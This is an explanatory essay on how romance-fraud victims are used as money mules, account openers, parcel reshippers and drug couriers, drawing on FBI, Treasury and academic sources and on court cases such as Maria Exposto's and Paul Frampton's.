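# How romance-fraud victims become money mules and unwitting accomplices

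## What money mules do and why frauds need them

A money mule receives the proceeds of a crime and passes them on for someone else. Some are victims of romance fraud, in which the offender pretends to love the victim to exploit them. WSB-TV's *Local woman reports romance scam* (2026) describes one such case near Atlanta. A woman accepted money through the payment app Zelle from "Yusuf", a man she had met on a Muslim dating app. He called it income from his side gigs and wanted her to move it through a second app, Cash App, into Bitcoin. Her bank closed her accounts, and when she went to the police, a detective told her she had served as a money mule.

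One person or a team may be behind a false lover. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime in the United States, uses a wider category than romance fraud. Its 2019 warning, *Cyber Actors Use Online Dating Sites To Conduct Confidence/Romance Fraud*, also covers false friendships and false family ties. Romance-baiting is romance fraud that leads the victim into a fake investment, often in cryptocurrency. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, gives "pig butchering" as another name for it.

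Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from so that criminals can use it. One part of this is layering, which means moving the money through several accounts or forms so that its origin is hard to trace. Yusuf's plan was layering on a small scale. To follow the money, an investigator would need records from a bank, then from a payment company, and would then have to link a Bitcoin address to a person. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research company Ipsos for the UK Home Office, similarly describes the purpose of money muling as putting distance between a crime and its payout through long chains of transactions.

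### Why a fraudster abroad needs local people

Many fraudsters live outside their victims' country, which makes it difficult to get a bank account there. Blaesi-Freed (2021), writing as a US Justice Department official in *Insight into International Fraud*, said that people are more willing to send money to an American account or address than to a foreign one, because the fraudster is usually posing as somebody in the United States. A lottery official or supplier who asks for payment to a bank on another continent invites questions. But opening an American account is harder for someone overseas than for someone who already lives in the country.

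The local account also protects the fraudster from the police. Richet (2013) pointed out in *Laundering Money Online* that tracing stolen funds leads investigators to the mule. The bank has the mule's real name and address on file, while the mule often has only photographs and a phone number for the fraudster.

A mule can also move the money before the bank reverses the payment. A transfer between two accounts in one country leaves a record at both ends, and the bank may be able to reverse it if the payer reports the fraud soon enough. The bank cannot recover banknotes that the mule has handed to someone or cryptocurrency that the mule has sent on, and it usually cannot recover a wire that a foreign bank has already paid out.

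American prosecutors treat the need for mules as a constraint on fraud. In 2020 the attorney general, William Barr, said that many foreign fraud enterprises find it difficult to profit from American victims without mules. The remark comes from *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against Approximately 2,300 Money Mules*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Texas. The release publicised a campaign against mules, so we would expect it to stress their importance. But there is also an independent argument for the claim, based on banking rules.

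### The argument that mules are scarcer than passwords

Florêncio and Herley, in *Phishing and Money Mules*, a paper they wrote at Microsoft Research in 2010, asked what limits the amount of money that thieves can take from online bank accounts. Most people would have answered that it was the number of passwords they could steal. Florêncio and Herley thought it was the number of mules they could recruit. They reasoned as follows:

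1. American banks must refund a consumer when a thief makes an electronic transfer from the consumer's account. A federal rule, Regulation E, limits the customer's loss to $50 if the customer reports it within two days of discovery, and carelessness with a PIN does not change that.
2. This promise would be ruinous if a password were enough to send money away untraceably and for good. Any dishonest customer could transfer savings to a second account of their own, report a theft and collect the refund.
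3. Banks make the promise and survive. So they must be able to reverse, or at least trace, any transfer that needs only a password. For payments they could not reverse, banks at the time generally wanted the customer to appear in person or confirm by phone.
4. A thief with a stolen password can therefore move the money but cannot make sure of keeping it. The thief needs an account holder who will accept a reversible transfer and then make an irreversible one.
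5. Once the theft comes to light, the bank undoes the transfer to the mule. The mule's own transfer stands, because the mule authorised it.

Suppose the thief sends the mule $100 from someone else's account, and the mule keeps $10 as commission and forwards the rest. After the bank reverses the first transfer, the account holder has lost nothing, the thief has $90 and the mule is $90 down. Florêncio and Herley concluded that the thief had really robbed the mule.

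Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that mules were in short supply. They cited researchers who found 8,310 stolen banking logins in ten days on a single network of infected computers, or roughly 300,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most of them handled only one transfer. At that rate, the network would have needed about 300,000 mules a year. The technology company Cisco put the ratio of stolen logins to available mule capacity at up to 10,000 to 1. Sellers on criminal forums were offering logins for 5% of the account balance or less, which suggests that getting the money out was the hard part.

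The price evidence is the weakest piece. Florêncio and Herley noted that published observations covered only offers, not completed sales, and in earlier work they had attributed the same low prices to forum sellers cheating their customers. The claim about who gets robbed is also shaky. Many mules cannot repay, and the 2010 paper's guess was that banks recover about 30% of what mules owe them. If that is right, the bank bears most of the loss. In *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, jabenninghoff (2012) relayed a different objection from Krebs, that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for such losses themselves. Florêncio and Herley had, however, limited their claims to American consumer accounts and accepted that Regulation E does not cover businesses.

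None of this much weakens the point about scarcity. A thief who robs a firm still has to turn a payment that the bank can recall into one that it can't. It is less clear how far the argument applies to other frauds. In a romance fraud, the fraudster often doesn't need a password because the victim sends the money willingly. In those cases, the reasoning about refunds for unauthorised transfers doesn't apply. A fraudster who can persuade the payer to buy gift cards or cryptocurrency may not need a mule. Fraudsters need mules most when the payer will only pay into an ordinary bank account, as companies usually do when settling an invoice.

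Fraudsters also need a steady supply of new mule accounts. In 2019, IC3 reported that fraudsters only briefly use the accounts that romance victims open. When a bank flags and closes one, the fraudster tells the victim to open another or starts work on a new victim. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* still describes foreign fraudsters as often relying on mules inside the United States, so the spread of cryptocurrency has not eliminated the use of mules.

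### An invented example: $40,000 from a building firm

In business email compromise, a criminal uses email to trick a firm into sending money to the criminal's account. Firms and other victims reported $3 billion in losses from this fraud in 2025, according to IC3. IC3's 2021 warning *Money Mules* notes that criminals can later use bank accounts opened in a romance victim's name for business email compromise.

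The people and figures in this example are invented. Ruth has $5,000 in her account and believes she is engaged to an engineer working overseas. The fraudster playing the engineer has also written to a building firm, posing as one of its suppliers, and given Ruth's account as the supplier's new bank details. The firm sends her $40,000. He tells Ruth the money is his fee for a contract. At his request, she wires $20,000 to a foreign account, withdraws $8,000 in cash for a courier, and buys $10,000 of cryptocurrency, which she sends to an address he has given her. He tells her to keep the remaining $2,000 for her trouble.

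A week later the real supplier asks for its money. The firm calls its bank, which asks Ruth's bank to return the payment.

| | Before anyone notices | If Ruth's bank returns only what is left of the payment | If Ruth's bank returns the full $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building firm | −$40,000 | −$38,000 | $0 |
| Ruth | +$2,000 | $0 | −$5,000, and she owes $33,000 |
| Ruth's bank | $0 | $0 | −$33,000 until Ruth repays it |
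| Fraudster | +$38,000 | +$38,000 | +$38,000 |

The recall affects only how the loss is divided among the firm, Ruth and her bank. The fraudster keeps $38,000 whatever happens. If the bank returns everything and Ruth pays off her debt, she will have lost the same $38,000 that the fraudster gained. Regulation E does not help the firm, because it is not a consumer, or Ruth, because she authorised her own transfers.

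Real recalls often go better than this one, because they come sooner. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion in attempted theft and froze $679 million, or 58%, according to the cybersecurity news site Security Point Break (2026). Florêncio and Herley listed five thefts from American organisations, all from Krebs's reporting, in which banks blocked or reversed about four fifths of some $5 million. Those five are not a random sample, but they show how much depends on whether the money is still in the mule's account when the recall arrives. Had the firm noticed on the first afternoon, before Ruth went to her bank, it might have got back all $40,000. Florêncio and Herley also noted that instructions to mules commonly stress urgency. The reason is presumably to get the money out before a recall arrives.

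### What the mule knows

Ruth believed her fiancé, but someone else making the same three transfers might have had doubts or been a partner in the fraud. *Money Mules*, a 2019 guide from the FBI's IC3, divides mules into three types on this basis. An unwitting mule is unaware of the crime and typically believes that the money belongs to a romantic partner or an employer. A witting mule suspects a crime, or ignores obvious signs of one, and carries on, for instance by opening more accounts after bank staff warn them. A complicit mule takes part knowingly and may advertise for business or recruit other people.

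A mule's grade can change over time. In the FBI's experience, witting mules generally began as unwitting ones, and some people are hard to place in any grade. The grade still matters to the mule because criminal liability often depends on knowledge. Methods also tend to differ by grade, which makes unwitting mules the easiest to trace. The U.S. Treasury observes that they are likely to use their own names and bank accounts, while complicit mules often work through false identities and shell companies.

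Jeffreson and colleagues report that the Home Office uses a fourth grade, the "unknowing" mule, whose account criminals use without the holder's knowledge, for example after stealing the holder's identity. The FBI's guide uses "unknowing" to mean unwitting, so the two terms are easily confused. In the British usage, Ruth is unwitting because she knew about the transfers but not the crime, while an unknowing mule knows about neither.

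### Romance victims, job applicants and paid mules

Fraudsters also recruit mules through fake job advertisements. Like many romance victims, these mules are unwitting. They believe that they are processing payments for a foreign company, under a title such as "clearing agent" or "account manager". In their interviews and survey, Jeffreson and colleagues found that people recruited through fake jobs had looked closely at the duties but hardly at all at the employer, whereas people asked by a friend or partner had not scrutinised the request at all, because they trusted the person. All nine of the former mules they interviewed were unwitting, so the study provides little evidence about people who knew what they were doing.

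Mules who work for a fee usually know more about the fraud than unwitting mules do, and they cost more. The U.S. Treasury describes a Maryland man who received victims' money from romance, investment and business email frauds and usually charged 20% or more to send it overseas. A court gave him 42 months in prison. At that rate, his cut of the building firm's $40,000 would have been at least $8,000, compared with Ruth's $2,000. But taking payment does not prove that a mule knows about the fraud, since fraudsters often tell unwitting mules to keep some of the money as a gift.

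A romance victim can also be worth more as a mule than as a source of cash. AARP's *Romance Scammer Turns Woman Into Unwitting 'Money Mule'* describes Denise, a 55-year-old Californian whose online suitor took about $5,000 from her. After she gave him access to her checking account, about $200,000 of criminal money went through it.

Two observations by Florêncio and Herley suggest why a romance-fraud victim is useful as a mule, though they were not writing about romance. First, a bank that lets a customer make an irreversible transfer of newly arrived money is in effect making a loan, because the customer will owe the sum if the deposit turns out to be fraudulent. That should favour a mule with savings over a student with an empty account. Second, a hired mule may decide to keep the money if too much arrives at once. Someone who thinks it belongs to a future husband has much less reason to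 do so.

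## Moving money, opening accounts and forwarding parcels

Fraudsters mostly ask romance victims to run ordinary errands. People legally send money to relatives, open bank accounts, start companies, post parcels and email copies of their passports every day. The errand becomes part of a crime because of where the money or goods came from, and the victim has only the fraudster's word for that.

### Receiving and forwarding money

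A mail carrier in Fort Lee, New Jersey, believed he was engaged to a model he had met on social media. She told him she was having problems with a family trust fund and asked him to speak to her lawyer, who explained how to receive payments and pass them on. In two months his account received almost $452,000, and he moved about $238,000 of it to a Philadelphia business's account. The US Postal Service's Office of Inspector General, whose agents investigated him in 2020, describes the case in *USPS Warns About Romance Scams* (2026).

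The model and the trust fund did not exist. Fraudsters had filed more than 70 applications for federal disaster loans on behalf of over 60 small businesses in about 23 states, and had listed the mail carrier's personal account to receive the payments. Unemployment benefits and counterfeit cheques also went into the account. He had been laundering money to accounts in Nigeria and China.

Some offenders tell victims that the money they are handling belongs to the offender. *Laundering Love*, a thesis based on more than 134,000 text messages between three offenders and 22 victims, quotes an offender who assured a woman that the funds were "legit money" and that she was his "beneficiary". He said a manager owed him the money, but it actually came from an American relief programme that helped employers meet their payrolls during the pandemic. Including a lawyer or manager in the story can explain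 why deposits arrive under a stranger's name.

The request also looks safer than it is. The standard advice on romance fraud, which IC3 repeats, is never to send money to someone you have met online. Someone who follows that advice may see nothing wrong with receiving money, since the lover appears to be taking the risk. But the mule can end up in debt to the bank, as Ruth did. Counterfeit cheques are especially risky because a bank may let the customer spend the money before it discovers the forgery. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *Be Smart! Reshipping Scams* (2021) warns that the person who deposited the cheque may have to repay it.

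Forwarded money leaves an obvious trail. FDIC OIG's *Public Service Alert*, from the inspector general of the agency that insures American bank deposits, tells banks to look for deposits from several apparently unrelated people, followed by a quick conversion into cryptocurrency or prepaid cards. The mail carrier's bank account showed much the same pattern. Loans for dozens of strangers' businesses came in, and large transfers went out. From these records, investigators took him for a thief until he showed them his chats with his fiancée.

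### Opening accounts

A fraudster can also ask the victim to open new accounts. The FBI's main public description of this tactic is an IC3 warning from August 2019. The warning describes a fraudster who first builds trust over a period of contact, which the FBI calls "grooming", and then persuades the victim to open a bank account on the pretext of sending or receiving funds. The accounts are disposable, so once a bank flags one, the fraudster may ask the victim to open another.

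The victim needs no financial knowledge. According to IC3's general guide to money mules, the fraudster decides which banks to visit, how many accounts to open and what type, and how much to withdraw each time.

Opening an account is legal and usually free, and couples who plan to marry often do it. When a bank first closes an account, the victim may think it is being overcautious. But every application leaves a record at another bank, and the FBI warns that mules may be unable to open accounts in future.

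By December 2021 fraudsters were also asking for cryptocurrency accounts. IC3 reported that romance victims and others were opening these themselves or sending copies of their personal information, and that criminals could later use the accounts in other frauds, such as fake technical support. The same warning mentions cryptocurrency wallets, which are software or devices that hold the keys to someone's coins. A fraudster can usually set up a wallet without giving a name, but an account at an exchange, where customers turn dollars into cryptocurrency, normally requires proof of identity, so the exchange account is probably more valuable. The U.S. Secret Service lists a request to link a bank account to a cryptocurrency account as a red flag in job offers. The link would be just as useful to a romance fraudster, because it lets money move from the bank to the exchange without anyone visiting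 a branch.

### Registering companies

In another version of the scheme described in the FBI's 2019 warning, the fraudster claims to be a European, or an American living abroad. After a few months he mentions a lucrative business opportunity. He says investors are ready to fund it but need an American bank account to pay into. He asks the victim to open one, or to register a limited liability company in her own name, and then to send the investors' money on to other accounts he controls.

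Investors explain the deposits better than a trust fund does, because the victim expects investors to be strangers who send large sums. It is also more natural for a firm to pay an invoice into a company account than into a stranger's personal account.

A Utah woman thought she was helping the man she loved start a business. Nearly $1 million of stolen money went through her accounts, and she spent three nights in jail after her arrest, according to *Scam victims can face criminal charges for helping fraudsters*, a July 2026 report by the Salt Lake City broadcaster KSL.

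One fraud can involve dozens of companies. The Record's *Romance and BEC scammer sentenced to 25 years over $9.5 million fraud* describes a Georgia man, Elvis Ogiekpolor, who worked with eight mules to open more than 50 fraudulent businesses and launder the proceeds of romance fraud and business email compromise. The Record does not describe the eight as romance victims, so the case is evidence of how useful companies are to launderers, but not of who usually registers them. Anyone who registers a company leaves a signed filing with a state office as well as the bank's records.

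### Forwarding parcels

Some thieves hold stolen card numbers but can't easily turn them into cash. They can buy laptops and phones, but many American shops won't ship to countries with a lot of card fraud. Reshipping gets around this by having someone in the United States receive the goods and forward them abroad.

USPS's *Foiled again* (2017) describes a postal customer in Midland, Pennsylvania, who suddenly started sending a lot of express parcels to Dubai. They were for a girlfriend he had never met, who said she was looking after her sick mother and needed help with her post. The goods came from sellers who had received fake emails saying that PayPal had paid them. The postmaster noticed the increase in parcels, and postal inspectors recovered all six packages. News4Jax's *Emotions high for victim who fell in love into scam* (2014) reports that a woman's online boyfriend asked her to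 send large boxes to his "business partner", using labels he supplied. Inspectors noticed that the postage was fake and found laptops, televisions and other electronics inside.

Real couples post things to each other, and the victim may already have posted something to the fraudster. The FBI's 2019 warning gives the example of a fraudster who, after a few months, asks for gifts or electronics to be sent to a foreign address. If the victim buys a laptop and posts it abroad, she loses her own money. If the laptop instead arrived by courier for her to send on, the errand looks the same at the post office, but she is helping to rob someone else.

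The best data on reshipping concern job seekers and are more than a decade old. Hao, Borgolte and colleagues (2015), in *Drops for Stuff*, analysed records from seven reshipping websites, dating from 2010 to 2015, which they obtained while working with the FBI and the Postal Inspection Service. The sites' operators advertised work-from-home jobs and rented out the recruits, known as "drops", to thieves with stolen cards. A drop would receive a parcel addressed to a stranger, repack the contents, attach a prepaid label and send it off, in most cases to the Moscow area. The labels often understated what was inside, and one described a new $399 games console as a used one worth $90.

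The busiest site handled 5,996 parcels in nine months and used 881 drops, an average of about seven parcels each. Drops generally lasted about 30 days from their first parcel, until just before their first payday. One site promised $2,500 a month, but Hao and colleagues found no message showing that anyone ever received a wage. One recruit asked on the second day when the first cheque would come. On day 35 the operator told the recruit to send all the remaining parcels in order to get it. The recruit asked again the next day and heard nothing more.

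Hao and colleagues also estimated that reshipping brought in $1.8 billion a year, a figure that needs some caution. They borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals: take two samples and see how many individuals turn up in both. Over seven months, 761 defrauded cardholders appeared in one site's records and 3,569 in another's, with three names in common. This gives

761 × 3,569 ÷ 3 × 12/7 ≈ 1.55 million cardholders a year,

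and the average loss per cardholder on the larger site was $1,157. The whole calculation rests on those three names. With two matches the total would have been $2.7 billion, and with six it would have been $0.9 billion. The method also assumes that every cardholder is equally likely to appear on either site, which is doubtful if the sites' customers bought their stolen cards from different sellers.

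Reshipping services were still dismissing people after about 30 days in 2023. That year, a leak exposed SWAT USA Drop, a Russian service with more than 1,200 drops available in the United States. Its control panel marked those about to be dismissed as "going to die", according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023), the news site of Brian Krebs, who had also worked on the 2015 study. The work has hardly changed since. In its July 2026 report, KSL interviewed another Utah woman who had put new labels on packages at home, thinking it was "the easiest job ever", and was facing threats of legal action.

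The 30-day figure does not apply to romance victims. Operators got rid of drops at that point because wages were due. Someone who forwards parcels for love expects no wages, so the fraudster can presumably keep using them for as long as they believe in the relationship.

### Lending an identity

Sometimes the fraudster wants only a copy of a passport or a few photographs. The U.S. Justice Department's December 2025 press release *Nigerian Resident Sentenced to 33 Months Imprisonment* lists several aims of romance fraud, including getting money, gaining access to a victim's passport, email accounts or national identification number, and inducing victims to take part unintentionally in fraud against other people.

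*Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) reviewed 50 studies of how romance fraudsters work. It found that fraudsters use earlier victims' documents to support a false identity and their photographs to fill a new dating profile. In some cases, they buy gifts for a new victim with an earlier victim's card details. Anyone who searches for the photographs online, as the FBI recommends, may find a real person who is unaware of the new fraud.

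A victim can contribute to a fraud in this way without feeling that they are doing a favour. People who are dating send each other pictures, and a scan of a driving licence may seem reasonable to show a future spouse. Job applicants take the same risk. The reshipping sites collected passports and licences from applicants, and if a drop proved unreliable, the operators could give these documents to the thieves, who could then open bank accounts or credit cards in the drop's name.

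Other victims play a more active part. Laura Kowal, for instance, created companies and fake profiles for the fraudster who had deceived her.

### The case of Denise

Denise, the divorced Californian whose checking account was used to move about $200,000 of criminal money, according to AARP, went through several of these stages in six months. She met her suitor on the dating site Zoosk in April 2020. He said he was a construction engineer who lived nearby. They never met in person, because there was always a reason not to: lockdowns, a sudden illness, a hospital stay, a job in another state. They mostly texted and sometimes spoke by phone. He sent flowers a few times, and a glass keepsake engraved with their names and the words "My better half".

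The first favour AARP mentions was to buy him expensive Google Play gift cards. He promised to repay her and never did.

She also gave him access to her checking account. The $200,000 went through it gradually, and Denise says some of it came from unemployment fraud. AARP does not say which transfers she made and which he made. If she questioned him, he started a fight and accused her of being insensitive or untrusting.

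In October, when Denise had $18 left in the account, he took $10 of it and stopped answering. She reported him to the FBI later that month and had still not heard back when AARP published her story. By then she had seen his profile on another dating site, Plenty of Fish, under a different name.

Denise seems to have had little to do as a mule. AARP mentions no new account, company or parcels. The account already existed in a real customer's name, and he needed only access to it.

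### Which tasks need someone in person

Much of this work doesn't require the victim to leave the house.

| Task | By phone or computer | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding money | Bank transfers, payment apps, cryptocurrency | Withdrawing cash |
| Opening accounts | Online applications | Applications at a branch |
| Registering a company | Signing and filing forms | Sometimes collecting documents |
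| Forwarding parcels | Receiving labels and instructions | Taking in, repacking and handing over each parcel |
| Lending an identity | Sending scans and photographs | Usually nothing |

Forwarding parcels is the only task on the list that always requires a person at an address, though registering a company occasionally does too. Leaked financial records from SWAT USA Drop included the cost of sending drops to collect legal documents for new front companies.

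Victims who work in person meet people who haven't been deceived and can spot the fraud, such as the postmaster in Midland. Hao and colleagues found that drops became suspicious when post office clerks asked where their labels had come from. In response, the operators banned labels bought with stolen cards and fined customers up to $1,000 for using them. Banks can detect mules from their records alone, but the mail carrier had already forwarded more than half of the $452,000.

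Goods are also harder to control than money, because a drop can keep the laptop. Some reshipping sites made drops photograph what they had received, and sites paid customers up to 15% of an item's value if a drop stole it. According to KrebsOnSecurity, SWAT hired contractors to test drops' honesty by sending them fake jewellery. A fraudster who can log in to a victim's bank account doesn't need such tests, because he can see the balance and move the money himself.

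## Carrying drugs, collecting cash and setting fires

Some errands can put a victim in prison for years or get somebody killed. Fraudsters have sent victims through airports with hidden drugs and to strangers' houses to collect cash, and have talked others into arson. Like a reshipper, a drug courier takes a package from one stranger and passes it to another, but the courier also travels with the package and has to get it past customs.

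### American couriers and Operation Cocoon

In 2013 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection started Operation Cocoon, a programme to spot likely drug couriers and alert police in the countries they were flying to. Scott Brown, an ICE official, described it at a February 2016 hearing, recorded in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Do You Know What Is in Your Suitcase?* (2022). He said that since October 2013 the agencies had identified 144 people whom officers had intercepted with drugs. Eighty-three were US citizens, and about 30 of those were still in prison abroad.

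The couriers were about 59 years old on average, according to Brown's written testimony, *International Drug Smuggling Scams Targeting Seniors* (2016). The oldest was 87, and agents persuaded a 97-year-old man not to leave. The seized drugs totaled 496 kilograms, nearly all of it methamphetamine and cocaine.

It is unclear how many of the 144 were romance victims, because Brown said the gangs also recruited through fake inheritances and business deals and gave no breakdown. He also could not vouch for the innocence of all 30 prisoners. ICE was counting them by the rough method of checking who had not flown home. But the total leaves out every courier the agencies failed to identify. One was a retired pastor from Maine, whose case the agencies learned about through the committee's tip line.

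The organisers were harder to catch. The operation had led to the arrest of 15 "facilitators", nine of them in Spain. A Justice Department official told the senators she did not believe anyone had yet brought her department a case to prosecute. Business Insider later cited a New York Times report that critics thought the programme did too little to protect Americans who carried drugs unknowingly. Brown said the gangs had responded by switching to younger couriers from other countries. If so, arrests of elderly Americans could fall while the gangs continued to deceive couriers.

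### Two men who hoped to get their money back

The pastor's son, Andrew Martin, told the senators that his father was 70, single and lonely when he met "Joy" on a chat site. She claimed to be a Nigerian artist living in Britain who was too poor to eat properly. He received $1,000 a month from Social Security, the US state pension, and sent her part of it for six years, often instead of paying rent to his daughter.

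Joy said she had inherited a valuable estate in South America but couldn't get a visa to collect the deed from Peru. The pastor promised to fetch it if she could pay for his trip, and she dropped the subject. In 2015 he married a local woman and told Joy that their relationship had to end. She reminded him of his promise and offered him a large sum to keep it.

He was broke and wanted to recover what he had given her, so he flew to Lima against his new wife's advice. After ten days, a man brought him two sealed packages that felt like books and said airport security was welcome to inspect them. Officers in Madrid found nearly two kilograms of cocaine. He pleaded guilty, and a Spanish court sentenced him to six years, which his son said was the minimum for that quantity.

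According to his son, the pastor had chosen someone else by the time he travelled. The son said his father still trusted Joy as a friend and felt bound by his promise, and that the money he had lost to her gave him a reason to accept her offer. The son wanted his father released, but the Justice Department official said she had no basis to conclude that the pastor was anything but a victim.

Daniel Seibert, a 79-year-old from Arizona, thought he was owed unclaimed funds and described no romance. Over six years he had sent about $150,000 to people who emailed him about money held in banks. One of them paid for him to travel to Britain, Dubai and Japan, and he expected to collect his funds at the end of the trip. On the way he was to pick up a package, which the contact described as a thank-you present for a Japanese banker. Seibert found this plausible because he knew that gifts were customary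 in Japan. He had visited 76 countries and also wanted to see Dubai. ICE agents stopped him at an airport in Georgia before he picked up the package, so its contents are unknown.

### Maria Exposto in Malaysia

Maria Exposto, a mother of four from Sydney, believed she was engaged to "Captain Daniel Smith", an American soldier serving in Afghanistan. The Conversation reports that she left Australia to sign documents that would let him retire and marry her. She travelled to China. The New Daily (2019) reports that shortly before she was due to leave, a man asked her to take a black backpack to Melbourne, and that she thought it contained only clothes.

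In December 2014 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found about 1.1 kilograms of methamphetamine in the backpack. Malaysia treated anyone caught with 50 grams as a trafficker, and the penalty for trafficking was death by hanging, according to The Daily Star's *Australian grandmother escapes death in Malaysia drugs case*.

The High Court acquitted Exposto in 2017 because it accepted that she did not know about the drugs. In 2018 the Court of Appeal convicted her and sentenced her to death. The judges treated hers as a routine case of a courier pleading ignorance, and thought she had acted innocently only to avoid detection. The Federal Court acquitted her for good in November 2019, almost five years after her arrest.

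According to Malay Mail's (2020) summary of the Federal Court's written reasons, the chief justice found that Exposto had fallen in love with Smith over two years online and trusted him completely, and that Smith had defrauded her of money before using her to carry drugs. The court rejected the argument that she had deliberately ignored the obvious, because nothing about the errand had looked at all suspicious to her.

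The Court of Appeal's doubt had some basis, because an innocent courier and a well-prepared guilty one may behave the same way at customs. Their behaviour there is therefore weak evidence of guilt or innocence. Messages sent long before the flight are better evidence.

### Whitty's study of one courier

In *Drug mule for love* (2021), Monica Whitty, a psychologist who specialises in online fraud, used messages of this kind to study how a fraudster turns a romance victim into a courier. She examined the case of one woman arrested for drug trafficking, interviewed the woman, her legal team and members of her family, and analysed her chat logs and emails. Whitty used grounded theory, in which the researcher builds categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed set.

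Earlier researchers had divided romance fraud into stages. Whitty found a variation on those stages in this case and renamed the sequence the "romance scammers" strategy model. She also found the persuasive techniques that earlier studies had described, along with several new ones:

- framing messages both positively and negatively;
- unconditional positive regard, a term from psychotherapy for accepting people whatever they say or do;
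- activating the norms of romantic relationships, or what couples expect of each other;
- cognitive immersion, which means absorbing the victim's attention;
- manipulating roles;
- sleep deprivation;
- "signing is believing", Whitty's name for a technique that involves signatures.

Some of these probably make victims more likely to agree to an odd request. A tired person who spends hours a day absorbed in a conversation is less able to question a travel plan. If partners are supposed to help each other, refusing to carry a bag can feel like a betrayal.

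The chat logs are the strongest evidence, because nobody was preparing a legal defence when the couple wrote them. The interviews are weaker, since a defendant, her lawyers and her relatives all have reasons to stress how little she knew. A single case also can't show which techniques mattered. Whitty would have needed to compare the woman with people who received similar messages and refused to travel.

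Whitty has also been an expert witness in more than ten international cybercrime cases, including that of an Australian accused of drug smuggling in Japan, according to Monash University's *Monash cyberpsychology researcher honoured with Lifetime Achievement Award*. Her testimony helped secure Exposto's first acquittal, according to a news report reposted by Witness Directory. She is therefore not a detached observer of these trials. That doesn't make her findings wrong, but other researchers have yet to test them on a larger set of couriers.

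### Donna Nelson in Japan

A Japanese court convicted Donna Nelson of drug smuggling even though it believed a fraudster had tricked her. Nelson, from Perth, Australia, had met a man online in 2020 who said he was the Nigerian owner of a fashion business, and she hoped to marry him. Yamaguchi reports in *Japanese court convicts Australian of drug smuggling* that the man paid for her to travel to Japan through Laos, where he asked her to collect dress samples from an acquaintance. In January 2023, customs officers at Narita airport found about two kilograms of methamphetamine under a false bottom in her suitcase. The man was supposed to meet her in Japan but never appeared.

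The presiding judge at Chiba District Court said that Nelson had sensed something was wrong and that the suitcase might hold something illegal, but that she went ahead when she could have stopped. In December 2024 he sentenced her to six years, rather than the ten prosecutors had asked for, because he felt some sympathy for her, as her wish to marry had been exploited. The Tokyo High Court dismissed her appeal in September 2025 (Newsday, 2025). *Aussie grandma ends fight against drug smuggling bust* (Bunch) reports that she decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court and will ask to serve her sentence in Australia.

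Like Exposto, Nelson expected to marry the man who sent her and collected a bag from someone else in a third country. In the FBI's terms for money mules, the Malaysian court found Exposto unwitting, while the Japanese court in effect found Nelson witting, because she suspected a crime and carried on. The courts applied different laws, but they also reached different conclusions about how uneasy each woman had felt, which nobody can observe directly.

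### Paul Frampton in Argentina

Paul Frampton, a 68-year-old particle physicist at the University of North Carolina, thought he had met the swimsuit model Denise Milani online. Physics World's *Paul Frampton hit by 56-month drugs sentence* reports that he flew to Bolivia in January 2012 expecting to meet her. She wasn't there, but he was given a suitcase that supposedly belonged to her. He took it as far as Buenos Aires on the way to Brussels. When his onward ticket failed to arrive, he decided to go home, and officers arrested him minutes before he boarded, according to MercoPress (2012). The suitcase contained about two kilograms of cocaine, and Frampton had put his unease in writing before his arrest.

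Prosecutors relied on text messages in which Frampton told "Milani" that he was "worried about the sniffer dogs" and was looking after her "special little suitcase". Three judges heard the case over three days and reached their verdict during a lunch break. They sentenced him to four years and eight months, which he was allowed to serve under house arrest.

APS News' *UNC Physics Professor is Convicted of Drug Smuggling in Argentina* (2013) reports Frampton's claim that he had been joking. He had made similar remarks about dogs in emails to a friend in Canada. Mark Williams, a mathematician who led the campaign to support him, complained that the messages had been presented with little context. The joke suggests that the possibility of drugs had crossed Frampton's mind, though a man carrying somebody else's suitcase through South America might well joke about them.

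### The Uber driver in Ohio

Lo-Letha Toland-Hall, a 61-year-old who had driven for Uber for more than a decade, had no relationship with the people who used her. On the morning of 25 March 2024 she accepted a request in the app to collect a package from a house near South Charleston, Ohio.

The house belonged to William Brock, then 81. ABC News' *What we know about the shooting of an Uber driver in Ohio* reports that he had spent a couple of hours on the phone with a man who said that Brock's nephew was in jail after a car crash and needed bond money. The man wanted $12,000. The calls had turned to threats to kill Brock and his family unless Hall phoned to confirm that she had the cash, according to Dayton Daily News' *83-year-old man gets 21 years to life for murder of Uber driver* (2026).

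Hall, who was unarmed, asked about the package. Brock thought she was one of the gang, pointed a gun at her, took her phone and demanded to know who the callers were. He shot her when she tried to get back into her car and again during the struggle that followed, six times in all. She died in surgery.

In January 2026, a jury rejected Brock's claim of self-defence and convicted him of murder, felonious assault and kidnapping (Associated Press, *83-year-old man convicted of killing Uber driver*, 2026). The judge sentenced him to 21 years to life, made up of 15 to life for the murder and six years for using a gun (Law&Crime, *Man tricked by scammers into fatally shooting defenseless Uber driver 6 times*). Brock planned to appeal.

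Nobody had identified the callers by then, although a detective had spoken to one of them from Brock's house on the day of the shooting. The caller said he was a police officer. When the detective told him that the driver was in hospital, he promised to be there in 20 minutes but never came.

Anthony Pratkanis, a psychologist who studies fraud, told reporters that the case was unusual because fraudsters generally prefer payments that can be made without meeting in person, such as wire transfers and gift cards. Avoiding contact also protects couriers, because a person whose savings are at stake may attack whoever comes to the door.

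In *The Grandparent Scam* (2024), Michelle Espinoza used the killing to develop the idea of "human layering". Espinoza argued that fraudsters pass a crime through a series of people, some of them victims, just as launderers layer money through accounts. Each extra person gives the police someone else to find and question, perhaps in another jurisdiction, until the case costs more to investigate than most forces will spend.

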